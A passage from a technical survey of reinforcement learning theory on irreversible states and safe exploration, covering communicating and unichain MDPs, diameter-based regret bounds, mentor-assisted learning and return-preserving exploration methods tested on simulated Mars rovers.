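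The averages can also agree because every robot ends up in the pit. This happens with probability 1 if the robots always take "ledge", and both averages are then zero. Baumann and colleagues prove that the averages agree in the long run whenever the chain has a single recurrent class and does not visit its states in a fixed cycle. The pit alone is such a class, so ergodic rewards are not evidence that an agent can return.

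Baumann and colleagues' own example has this form. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. The direct route takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, but a robot on the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, earning 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. Baumann and colleagues use the example to illustrate non-ergodic rewards, which fits their stricter definition, where the averages must agree from the first step. In the long run the averages do agree, because every robot on the direct route is eventually destroyed and then earns nothing. The average per trip is misleading because the expected total over enough trips already favours the safe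 route.

### Unichain and weakly communicating MDPs

Two weaker conditions allow for states that the agent leaves for good. An MDP is *unichain* if every policy with one fixed action per state produces a chain with a single recurrent class and possibly some transient states, which the chain eventually stops visiting. It is *weakly communicating* if the agent can travel between any two states in some closed set (one that no action leads out of) and all states outside that set are transient under every policy.

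Small changes to the robot separate the four conditions.

| Model | Ergodic (textbook) | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and H, with "go" and "back" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D, H and R, without "ledge" | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the same, plus "wait" at the dock | no | no | yes | yes |
| D, H and R, plus a crate that the robot leaves once | no | yes | no | yes |
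| all five states and all actions | no | no | no | no |

In the third model, a robot that waits at the dock and takes "ramp" at H stays at the dock forever if it starts there, and otherwise ends up moving only between H and R, so this policy has two recurrent classes. In the fourth model, no action leads back to the crate.

Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating, and every MDP with either of these properties is weakly communicating. Neither property implies the other, as the third and fourth models show. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) likewise notes that a communicating MDP may or may not be unichain.

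Even a weakly communicating MDP can contain the pit. If "ledge" were the only action at H, the robot would eventually fall under every policy. The MDP would be both unichain and weakly communicating, with {P} as the closed set. Weak communication excludes only traps that some policy could avoid forever. In Memmi's terms, every state in the closed set is a home state, but the designer cannot choose which states those are.

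### The diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around an MDP by its diameter. For each ordered pair of states, they take the policy that gets from the first to the second fastest on average. The diameter is the longest of these average times:

$$D(M) = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\,[\,T(s' \mid \pi, s)\,],$$

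where T(s′ | π, s) is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from s to s′. For the robot without "ledge", the average times are as follows.

| From | To D | To H | To R |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | 1 | 2 |
| H | 1 | – | 1 |
| R | 2.25 | 1.25 | – |

The longest trip, from R to D, combines the climb with one step for "back", so the diameter is 2.25.

A finite MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. With "ledge" and the pit included, the diameter is infinite because no policy leads out of the pit. The average time from L to D is also infinite, because one time in ten the robot never arrives.

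Disabling "ledge" does not make the diameter finite if L and P stay on the list of states, because the diameter is defined over all listed states, including those the robot cannot reach. The reset property concerns only the states it can reach.

### The role of return in regret proofs

A learner's regret after T steps is the reward it has missed compared with the best long-run average ρ*:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

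If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward approaches the best possible one. For a communicating MDP with S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that their algorithm UCRL2 has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a regret of at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

UCRL2 keeps a set of all MDPs plausible given its observations. It picks the most favourable one and follows the best policy for it, so it tries whatever might turn out well. It revises the set whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles.

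The proof needs a finite diameter D to limit the reward lost to a mistake. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner give the argument in a shorter, earlier paper with the same title. Let u(s) be the highest expected reward over the next i steps from state s. An agent in state s₀ can reach any other state s₁ in at most D steps on average and then act as if it had started there, missing at most D points on average. So u(s₁) can't exceed u(s₀) by more than D, however large i is. The regret from a wrong estimate of the transition probabilities is then at most the error times D, and the errors shrink as the learner gathers data.

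This step fails when the model includes the pit. If the robot earns a point for every step outside the pit, it earns i fewer points over i steps in the pit than at the dock, so there is no fixed limit on the loss from a single mistake.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee can be weak. For the robot without "ledge", with S = 3, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above T, the most that any learner could lose, for about the first 1.8 million steps. Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable, though. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for large enough models, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) on some MDP with diameter D. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) also uses the diameter, giving an upper bound in terms of D³ on the coefficient of log T in the best achievable regret.

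Some earlier proofs assumed textbook ergodicity, under which an agent reaches every state whatever policy it follows. Such an agent never has to plan how to reach a state it knows little about. Jaksch and colleagues call a finite diameter "the much weaker and more natural assumption".

Bartlett and Tewari (2009), in *REGAL*, weaken the assumption further, to weakly communicating MDPs. They replace the diameter with the most total reward an agent can lose by starting in one state instead of another. Suppose state 1 gives a reward of 0.9 per step and state 2 gives 1, one action leads from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.01, and nothing leads back. The diameter is infinite, but an agent that starts in state 1 loses only 0.1 per step for an average of 100 steps, or 10 in total. A one-way move to the best state does no harm by this measure, so a learner needs a way to reach good states rather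 than a way back to every state it has left. Bartlett and Tewari's practical algorithm needs an upper limit on this loss in advance. They also proposed a version without this requirement, but Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in its proof.

Weaker assumptions also rule out some mathematical tools. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study agents that must also keep a second long-run average, such as a safety score, above a threshold. In a unichain MDP, the possible long-run frequencies of states and actions form a polytope, so linear programming applies. They no longer form a polytope if "wait" is added at the dock. No policy that depends only on the current state can make a robot that starts at the dock spend exactly half its time waiting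 there and the other half shuttling between H and R. If it never takes "go", it never leaves the dock, and if it sometimes does, the trips use up some of its time. It can get arbitrarily close to this split by switching rarely between waiting and shuttling. Yu and colleagues prove that only such boundary cases are missing from the possible frequencies in a weakly communicating MDP, so designers can still replace the constraint with a suitable penalty. They leave open whether this works when the agent can get permanently stuck in different parts of the MDP.

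### When one mistake is permanent

Without some assumption about return, no learner can guarantee low regret. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent does not know which is which. It cannot find out without risking permanent low reward, and it may get only one attempt.

Some papers avoid this result by redefining regret to compare the agent with the best policy *from the agent's current state onwards*. A robot in the pit then has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) studies a goal of this kind, in which the agent's performance must approach the best possible in every environment under consideration. It proves that such an agent eventually causes every conceivable event either to happen or to become impossible, because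 it has to keep trying everything. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper calls "incapacitated". The theorem assumes that the agent can never count on near-maximal rewards forever, since it could then stop exploring.

Fruit and colleagues present their algorithm, TUCRL, as working in any finite MDP. They mainly want it to handle states that are included in the state space but can't be reached. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a single hole in the middle is a valid state, but a player who starts with an intact wall can never reach it. UCRL2 assumes that states it has never seen are highly rewarding, so it keeps trying to reach them, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. TUCRL provisionally rules out a move to an unseen state once it has tried the action often enough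 without seeing that result. After 10,000 steps in a model with five states and three actions each, about 26 tries are enough. The required number rises over time, so TUCRL later treats the move as possible again.

Although TUCRL removes the need to know which states are reachable, it still assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This is the reset property, AG EF init. The robot meets the assumption if the designer disables "ledge", even if L and P remain on the list of states, and violates it if "ledge" is available.

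### Resets between episodes

Most training in reinforcement learning avoids the problem by running in episodes. After a fixed number of steps, or after a failure, the experimenter or the simulator puts the agent back at the start. This reset adds an arrow to the transition graph from wherever the episode ends, including the pit, to the dock.

When episodes have a fixed length K, the state has to include the step number, and every policy returns the robot to "at the dock, step 0" after K steps. This is a stronger property than that of a communicating MDP, in which the agent has to choose to return. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that every task with episodes of limited length has a unique steady state under any policy. Researchers had usually assumed this property for agents that learn without interruption. Fruit and colleagues note that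 benchmarks with resets, such as Atari games and cart pole balancing, satisfy their assumption about the starting state.

The training setup provides this guarantee, and a policy that relies on it can fail without it. Suppose the robot earns one point for each successful climb or jump, and each episode lasts five steps. If it always takes "ledge", it earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points per episode on average. If it always takes "ramp", it earns 1.63, because slips slow it down. Training that compares these two policies will favour the ledge, since a fall wastes at most the rest of a short episode. Without resets, the robot that always takes the ledge makes nine successful jumps on average and then stays in the pit forever, while one that always takes the ramp earns about 444 points over 1,000 steps.

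The resets are easy to overlook because they cost nothing in the model. In a simulator this is accurate, but for a physical robot somebody has to climb into the pit. (Some researchers train the agent to perform its own resets, which works only where a way back exists.)

### Asking a mentor

An agent with neither resets nor a guaranteed way back needs a source of information other than its own mistakes. It could know a safe policy in advance or ask someone. It could also keep to policies that preserve a required probability of return under its current beliefs, as Moldovan and Abbeel propose.

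Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking for help forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They obtain a positive result when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. At that stage, they considered only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, not whether it also does its job well.

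*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to reward. Its MDP may have infinitely many states and permanent traps, and nobody resets the agent. At each step, the agent may ask a mentor which action they would take in the current state. The agent never sees its rewards. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own, when both start from the same state and each then follows its own trajectory. If the mentor avoids the pit and the agent falls in, the agent's regret rightly keeps growing.

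In place of ergodicity, Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good a guide in a similar one. Each state is a point in n dimensions. If P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state and π_m is the mentor's policy, they require

$$\lVert P(s, \pi_m(s)) - P(s, \pi_m(s')) \rVert_{TV} \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

The left side is the largest difference that copying the mentor's action from s′ could make to the probability of any outcome in s. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization". The agent then proceeds as follows:

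1. A learning algorithm that imitates the mentor proposes an action.
2. If the agent has a record of the mentor choosing that action within a distance ε of the current state, it takes the action.
3. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the answer and records it.

The algorithm also queries the mentor at random moments to keep training the imitator. At the hall, a robot with this algorithm would never take "ledge" on its own unless it had seen the mentor do so in a similar state.

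The theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class. (For some classes, the next state must also not be too predictable.) Up to logarithmic factors and constants, both the regret and the number of questions are then at most

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches at least the mentor's, while its questions become rarer.

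The proof limits both the number of wrong actions and how much each can change the outcome. The imitator disagrees with the mentor about $T^{1/(2n+2)}$ times. When the agent follows the imitator in one of these cases, it has seen the mentor take the same action within a distance ε, so the action changes the probability of any outcome by at most Lε. Plaut and colleagues set ε to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, so the total change is about $L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, which tends to zero as T grows. A permanent mistake can lose up to T points, and multiplying that loss by the total change gives the bound. Unlike the proof for UCRL2, which limits the loss from a mistake, this proof allows a mistake to lose everything but shows that such mistakes are unlikely.

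According to Plaut and colleagues, two 2019 papers, one by Maillard and co-authors and the other by Kosoy, had already used outside help to limit regret in MDPs with permanent traps, but only with finitely many states. Kosoy's agent can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so it does not guarantee return. An agent whose mentor takes "ledge" will learn to take it too. If the mentor always keeps the ability to return, the agent's chance of losing that ability through its own deviations tends to zero as the planned number of steps grows, but the chance can remain above zero for any fixed number of steps.

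The number of questions is also a practical obstacle. Ignoring constants, the bound allows the agent to ask at 3% of a million steps if states have one dimension, 10% if they have two and 53% if they have ten. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem.

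## Exploring an uncertain environment without losing the way back

An agent without a mentor can preserve its ability to return only if it knows something about its environment before it starts. Later work on using such knowledge built on two methods, published in 2012 and 2016. In the 2012 method, the agent has probabilities for the different ways its actions might work. In the 2016 method, it knows exactly where each action leads but not which places are dangerous.

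### A recall at a random time

Moldovan and Abbeel represent the agent's knowledge as a belief β, a probability distribution over possible sets of transition probabilities P. The agent leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T an operator recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and the agent switches to a return policy π_r. Let S_T be the state the agent is in at that moment, and let B be 1 if the agent ever gets home from there and 0 if it doesn't. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

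$$\exists \pi_r:\quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B]\,\Big] \;\ge\; \delta .$$

The innermost expectation is the chance of getting home from S_T. The middle one averages this chance over the states the agent might be in when it is recalled, and the outer one averages over the environments the agent considers possible. A helicopter that follows a 0.9-safe policy can therefore land safely with probability at least 0.9 when the experiment ends. If the agent were certain that its environment is communicating, every policy would satisfy the condition.

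Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose δ because δ = 1 is too strict for most machines. There is always a small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break them.

They assume that the recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so for γ = 0.99 the agent has 99 steps on average. Dangers that arise late in the trip then count for less. Take the robot from the earlier examples, and suppose that it takes "ledge" every time it is in the hall. Its chance of getting home when recalled is

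$$\frac{1-\gamma^2}{1-0.9\,\gamma^2},$$

which is 0.17 for γ = 0.99 but 0.85 for γ = 0.8, when the recall comes after four steps on average. With δ = 0.8 and an early recall, this policy counts as safe, although it drops the robot into the pit with probability 1 if nobody recalls it. The designer should therefore choose γ to match how long the agent will really be out.

### Simpler definitions that fail

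Moldovan and Abbeel also considered three simpler definitions and found a small model in which each of them goes wrong.

The kind of list of safe states and actions that a designer might prefer, as in supervisory control, cannot replace δ-safety. In the earlier ledge example, with δ = 0.8, the robot may cross twice but not three times, and a list can only allow or forbid crossing. The random recall time makes little difference if γ is high. For γ = 0.99, the chance of return is 0.82 with two crossings and 0.74 with three, instead of 0.81 and 0.729.

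Another idea is to require only that a way back probably exists, whatever it is:

$$\Pr_{\beta}\big(\text{some } \pi_r \text{ leads home with probability 1 under } P\big) \;\ge\; \delta .$$

This allows a different return policy for each possible environment, but the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. In the earlier case of two equally likely MDPs with different ways back, the condition holds even for δ = 1, although no single return policy is sure to work. The definition of δ-safety fixes the return policy before averaging over environments, so the same policy has to work for all of them.

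The last idea is to replace the belief with a single environment that has average transition probabilities. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its wheels can grip the ramp. With probability 0.8 every climb succeeds, and with probability 0.2 none does. In the averaged model, each climb succeeds with probability 0.8 regardless of earlier failures, so the robot can keep trying until it gets up and returns with probability 1. Its real chance of returning is 0.8, because if the first climb fails, all the others will too. Averaging treats a permanent fact about the ramp as a new random outcome at each attempt, which is the same mistake as merging the pit with the hall.

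### Why the exact condition is hard to check

Deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a formula like

$$(u \lor v \lor \lnot w) \land (\lnot u \lor w \lor x).$$

The agent starts at its home D, moves to a state S and waits there for the recall. To get home, it must pass through one group of states for each bracket, with one state for each of the bracket's three terms. It chooses one state from each group and can leave that state only if the corresponding term is true. The agent doesn't know which variables are true, so it treats every assignment as equally likely.

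If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can choose from each bracket a term that this assignment makes true. With m variables, its route then works with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ. If no assignment satisfies the formula, every assignment makes all three terms of some bracket false, and the agent always gets stuck there. Waiting at S is therefore δ-safe for δ = 2⁻ᵐ exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

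### A penalty for uncertainty

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard problem by checking a stricter condition that is easy to compute. They do use the environment with average transition probabilities p, but they subtract a penalty wherever the agent is unsure:

$$\sigma(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s,a,s') - p(s,a,s')\big)\big].$$

The penalty is zero for an action whose transition probabilities the agent knows, and negative for any other. With these penalties, the chance of return calculated from the average environment is provably never an overestimate, whatever policy the agent follows.

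The proof starts from the exact error. If V(s′) is the true chance of getting home from s′, averaging gets each step wrong by

$$\sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[(P(s,a,s') - p(s,a,s'))\,V(s')\big].$$

This is hard to compute because V depends on the unknown environment and on the policy. But V always lies between 0 and 1, so each term is at least min(0, P − p), and the penalty covers the worst case.

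For the ramp with uncertain grip, the penalty for each climb is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the average environment, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the penalties add up to 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimated chance of failure is 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments. An agent that uses the penalty will therefore turn down some trips that are safe enough.

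The return policy affects the constraint only through the chance of getting home from each state, so the algorithm can work in two steps:

1. It finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance v(s) of getting home from each state s. This is an ordinary MDP problem.
2. It finds the outbound policy that explores best among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Big( (1-\gamma)\,v(S_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(S_t, A_t) \Big) \;\ge\; \delta .$$

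The second step measures how well a policy explores by adding to the ordinary reward a bonus for visiting poorly known states. Many earlier exploration algorithms use such bonuses, and the constraint can be added to any of them. Linear programming solves both steps.

The agent then takes a single action, updates its belief and plans again, with its current state as the new home. This replanning weakens the guarantee. Within one plan, δ = 0.8 rules out a third crossing of the ledge. But once the robot has landed in the hall, the next plan starts there with a full allowance, regardless of earlier crossings. The robot may therefore keep crossing, and if it does, it will eventually fall into the pit. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against confusing a high probability of safety at every step with safety over the whole run, because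 an agent with only the first will eventually do something dangerous if it runs for long enough.

### The simulated Mars rover

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. In one world, the agent refuses a move because it knows of no way back, then makes the move after seeing more of the map. In randomly generated grids, the constraint increased the share of the map that the agent explored, because agents without it soon got stuck.

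For a more realistic test, they used a height map of a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so many of its moves were one-way. It started with heights from satellite data and measured nearby terrain more accurately as it drove. The table shows how much of its uncertainty about the heights (measured as entropy) it removed in 15,000 steps, and how long it took to plan each step.

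| Constraint | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| none | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained rover did worst because it drove into a crater early on and could not get out. The rover learned more than twice as much under even the strictest constraint, and 11 times as much under the loosest. A constraint of 0.98 on the average environment, without the penalty, did no better than having no constraint, as the ramp example would suggest. With δ = 1, the rover could not explore at all, since under its belief no slope was certain to be passable.

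These results come from one piece of terrain with a conveniently placed crater, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere. Planning was also slow, taking about 46 hours of computation for 15,000 steps at δ = 0.90, compared with 7 hours for the unconstrained rover.

### Known moves and unknown hazards

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simplifies the problem by making only safety uncertain. The agent knows the deterministic function f(s, a) that gives the next state, but not the safety value r(s) of a state, which must never fall below a threshold h. It starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and gets noisy measurements of r as it moves.

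To judge a place before going there, the agent relies on a limit L to how fast r can change with distance. If h = 0, r is at least 2 at some spot and r changes by at most 0.5 per metre, then everything within 4 metres of that spot is safe. More generally, from a safe set X where the agent knows r to within ε, it can certify

$$R^{\text{safe}}(X) = X \cup \{\, s : r(x) - \varepsilon - L\,d(s,x) \ge h \text{ for some } x \in X \,\}.$$

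Here d is the distance between two states. But the agent may be unable to get to a certified state safely, or to get out again. Two more operators deal with this. The first gives the states that the agent can reach from X in one step, and the second adds to X the states in a set S from which one step leads into X:

$$R^{\text{reach}}(X) = X \cup \{\, f(x,a) : x \in X \,\},$$

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S, X) = X \cup \{\, s \in S : f(s,a) \in X \text{ for some } a \,\}.$$

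Applying the second operator until nothing changes gives $\bar R^{\text{ret}}(S, X)$, the states with a path back to X that stays inside S. This is the backward search from the CTL check, restricted to certified states. The agent may enter only states that pass all three tests:

$$R_\varepsilon(X) = R^{\text{safe}}(X) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(X) \cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}(X),\, X\big).$$

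Suppose a one-way ring leads from home to x, from x to y and from y back home. The agent can reach x in one step, but it may not go there until it has certified y as well as x, because the only way back from x leads through y. It has to certify y from a distance, since it can only reach y through x.

The algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats this expansion as measurements come in. It models r with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values in unvisited states from nearby measurements and gives an upper and a lower bound for each state. SafeMDP uses the lower bounds to decide where the agent may go. It uses the upper bounds to find states where a good measurement could enlarge the safe set, and sends the agent to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path. It stops when the uncertainty about each of them is at most ε.

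Let η be the allowed probability of failure and S₀ the initial safe set, whose states must be connected to each other by safe paths. Write $\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0)$ for the set that results from applying $R_\varepsilon$ again and again, starting from S₀. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the agent never enters an unsafe state and that after finitely many measurements its safe set Ŝ satisfies

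$$\bar R_\varepsilon(S_0) \;\subseteq\; \hat S \;\subseteq\; \bar R_0(S_0).$$

The set on the left contains everything an agent could certify if it knew r to within ε, and the set on the right contains everything it could certify if it knew r exactly. SafeMDP therefore finds all the territory that any algorithm could find at that accuracy, and includes nothing unsafe. The number of measurements required grows with the size of the territory and with 1/ε², and is larger if r can change abruptly.

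The agent can also get from any state in Ŝ to any other without leaving the certified states. Its moves are deterministic, so it can always return if the certificates are correct.

### The rover that could not get stuck

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on the same part of Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 degrees to be cautious. The area had a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without entering the crater.

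They also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | What the rover did |
|---|---|
| no return requirement | avoided steep climbs but soon got stuck with no safe way out |
| no safety requirement | drove over the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| random moves | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| no preference for states that could enlarge the safe set | stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

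The first of these rovers got stuck because driving down into a crater is safe in itself, and the danger appears only when the rover needs to climb out. The second shows that a return requirement does little when the model is poor. Mars is flat in the model of the rover's movements, so a route back exists from everywhere, and only the safety values contain information about slopes.

Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, because the required ones make the rover very cautious. This makes the run weaker evidence for the theorem. They aimed for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run, and they note that Moldovan and Abbeel made the same choice.

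### What each method must know in advance

| | Moldovan and Abbeel | Turchetta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Results of actions | probabilities for the possible environments | exactly where each action leads |
| Danger | no separate information | a threshold and limits to how fast safety can change |
| Starting point | one home state | a set of safe, connected states |
| Guarantee | return with probability at least δ from a random recall | no unsafe state in the whole run, with probability at least 1 − η |

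Roderick and colleagues point out that the belief in the 2012 method contains a good deal of knowledge. The agent must know in advance how the observable features of a place determine what its actions do there. The simulated rover, for example, knows exactly which slopes it can climb, even though it doesn't know the heights.

The two methods also treat a failed climb differently. In Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, an agent that tries to climb too high a step stays where it is. Getting stuck is the only possible harm, so a return constraint is enough. In the 2016 test, a failed climb may damage the rover, so it needs a safety constraint too.

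SafeMDP offers a stronger guarantee because it makes stronger assumptions. It cannot represent random outcomes, such as a robot sometimes slipping on a ramp or a jump that usually succeeds. It also needs much less computation, because it checks for a way back with a simple search through a known graph, while the older method solves a large linear program at every step.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. They still treated actions as deterministic, but instead assumed a limit on how fast outcomes can vary between neighbouring states. The resulting safety guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability.

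### Learning random outcomes by practice

Roderick and colleagues allow actions whose effects are both random and unknown. Their agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but it must discover which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later. They compare the agent to a tightrope walker, who would practise on a low rope before crossing between two towers.

To make this exact, they give the agent a list of analogies. For two state–action pairs (s, a) and (u, b), the analogy matches each possible next state s′ with a next state α(s′), and the agent knows a number Δ for which

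$$\sum_{s'} \big|\,p(s,a,s') - p(u,b,\alpha(s'))\,\big| \;\le\; \Delta .$$

If Δ = 0, the two actions differ only in where they take place, so everything the agent learns from one applies to the other. The robot could learn about the ledge by jumping from a low step with the same shape, where a fall does no harm.

Practice can show that a fall is rare, but safety over an unlimited run requires falls to be impossible. The method therefore also uses τ, the smallest probability that any possible outcome can have. Suppose τ = 0.1 and Δ = 0. If falls were possible, the chance of seeing none in 44 practice jumps would be below 1%, so a robot that makes 44 jumps without falling can be confident that falls are impossible. On the actual ledge, it would fall about once in ten jumps and learn to stay away.

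The agent may take an action only if some policy then leads back to the initial safe set with probability 1 and without any dangerous action on the way. This requirement, almost-sure return, is stricter than the δ-safety of 2012. An agent in a room whose door locks behind it may be safe there, but it can never leave, even if there is little to gain inside. Roderick and colleagues call such regions "safe islands". Although the islands pose no danger, they exclude them so that the agent can still learn a nearly optimal policy.

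### Return with random moves in 2026

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend the 2016 approach to moves with known probabilities. As before, the agent doesn't know which states are safe. If I is the set of states that it has certified and X is the set it must be able to get back to, their one-step return operator is

$$r(X, I) = X \cup \{\, s \in I : \text{for some } a,\; \Pr(s' \in X) > 0 \text{ and } \Pr(s' \in I) = 1 \,\},$$

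where s′ is the state after taking a in s. An action qualifies if it might bring the agent closer to X and cannot take it out of I. The algorithm applies the operator until nothing changes, replaces I with the result and starts again, until I stops shrinking. It finds the same states as the removal algorithm for almost-sure return, so it drops the pit and then the ledge even if a fall does no damage and both are certified as safe.

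The agent also has to be careful on the way to a new state, because it might end up somewhere else. Shinde and colleagues therefore allow a step only if every possible outcome is certified and has a way back.

Shinde and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground robot in 80 trials across eight maps. The robot moved where it intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid to one of two diagonal squares, but it reached its goal safely in every trial. An earlier method that ignores randomness succeeded in 35% of the trials and entered an unsafe state in the rest, even though they had improved it to check its next intended state and replan if necessary. The noise was extreme, so the comparison shows that ignoring randomness can be disastrous, but not how much harm it usually does.

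The guarantee became harder to keep as the problems became more realistic. For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement because tracking complicated sets of states would take too much computation. The agent checks only that it will probably be safe after the next move. In 425 runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time, entered an unsafe state 7% of the time, and did neither in the remaining 23%. The earlier method reached the goal 42% of the time and entered an unsafe state 50% of the time. Letting the new agent take more risk whenever it ran out of places to explore raised its success rate to 88% and its violation rate to 10%. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the failures to badly chosen settings for the Gaussian process, so the missing return requirement may have played only a small part.

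They also lose the guarantee when a robot arm has to push its way past several containers without tipping any of them too far. Their method computes a safe set for each container separately and lets the arm move only where all the sets overlap. The overlap may contain no way back even if each set does, just as two nonblocking supervisors can block each other. Pushing the containers also moves them, which can close an open route. In 55 simulated trials, the arm still did well with the more cautious of two settings, reaching the other side of the table in 76% of trials and never tipping a container beyond the limit. The version that ignored randomness reached it in 36% and exceeded the limit in 51%.

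### Faster estimates of safety

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulates, because the time for an update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the reach and return operators of SafeMDP, again assumes known, deterministic moves, and changes only how the agent estimates safety. The agent estimates a state's safety as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of it. A new measurement affects only nearby states, so the update time does not grow with the number of measurements.

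The error of this estimate is at most

$$L\lambda + \text{(a term for measurement noise)},$$

where L again limits how fast safety changes with distance. More measurements shrink the noise term, but not Lλ, which comes from averaging over places that really do differ. A smaller λ reduces it but leaves fewer measurements to average. Murali and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout with high probability and that its exploration ends after a limited number of moves.

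On a Martian map of 40 by 40 squares, the exploration phase of Murali and colleagues' method took 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for an older method based on Gaussian processes. The new method had no safety violations and the older one had one. Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified "nearly three times as many safe states". That comparison needs some caution because the older method stops expanding its safe set early by design, and the reported count of 1,979 safe states is larger than the 1,600 squares on the map. The gain in speed is more convincing, since it follows from how the estimate works. However, the estimates are cautious, so the agent needs more iterations to expand its safe set.

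### Staying safe without a way back

Other methods from 2026 have no return requirement. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* presents one, for a problem close to that of the founding methods. The agent doesn't know where its actions lead and must never violate a constraint while it learns. The constraint has to hold at all future times, so the agent cannot satisfy it by stopping the experiment just before a crash.

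*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) draws the same distinction between states that are safe now and states that remain safe under the agent's policy. A car heading for a wall at full speed is safe until it hits the wall, but it cannot remain safe if it is too close to brake in time.

Staying safe forever is a weaker requirement than being able to return safely. If an agent can always get back, without danger on the way, to a safe place where it can stay, then it can stay safe forever. The converse is false, because on Roderick and colleagues' safe islands an agent can stay safe forever but cannot leave. The robot in the pit is an extreme case. If the constraint forbids only damage, and the fall does none, the robot satisfies the constraint permanently by staying there.

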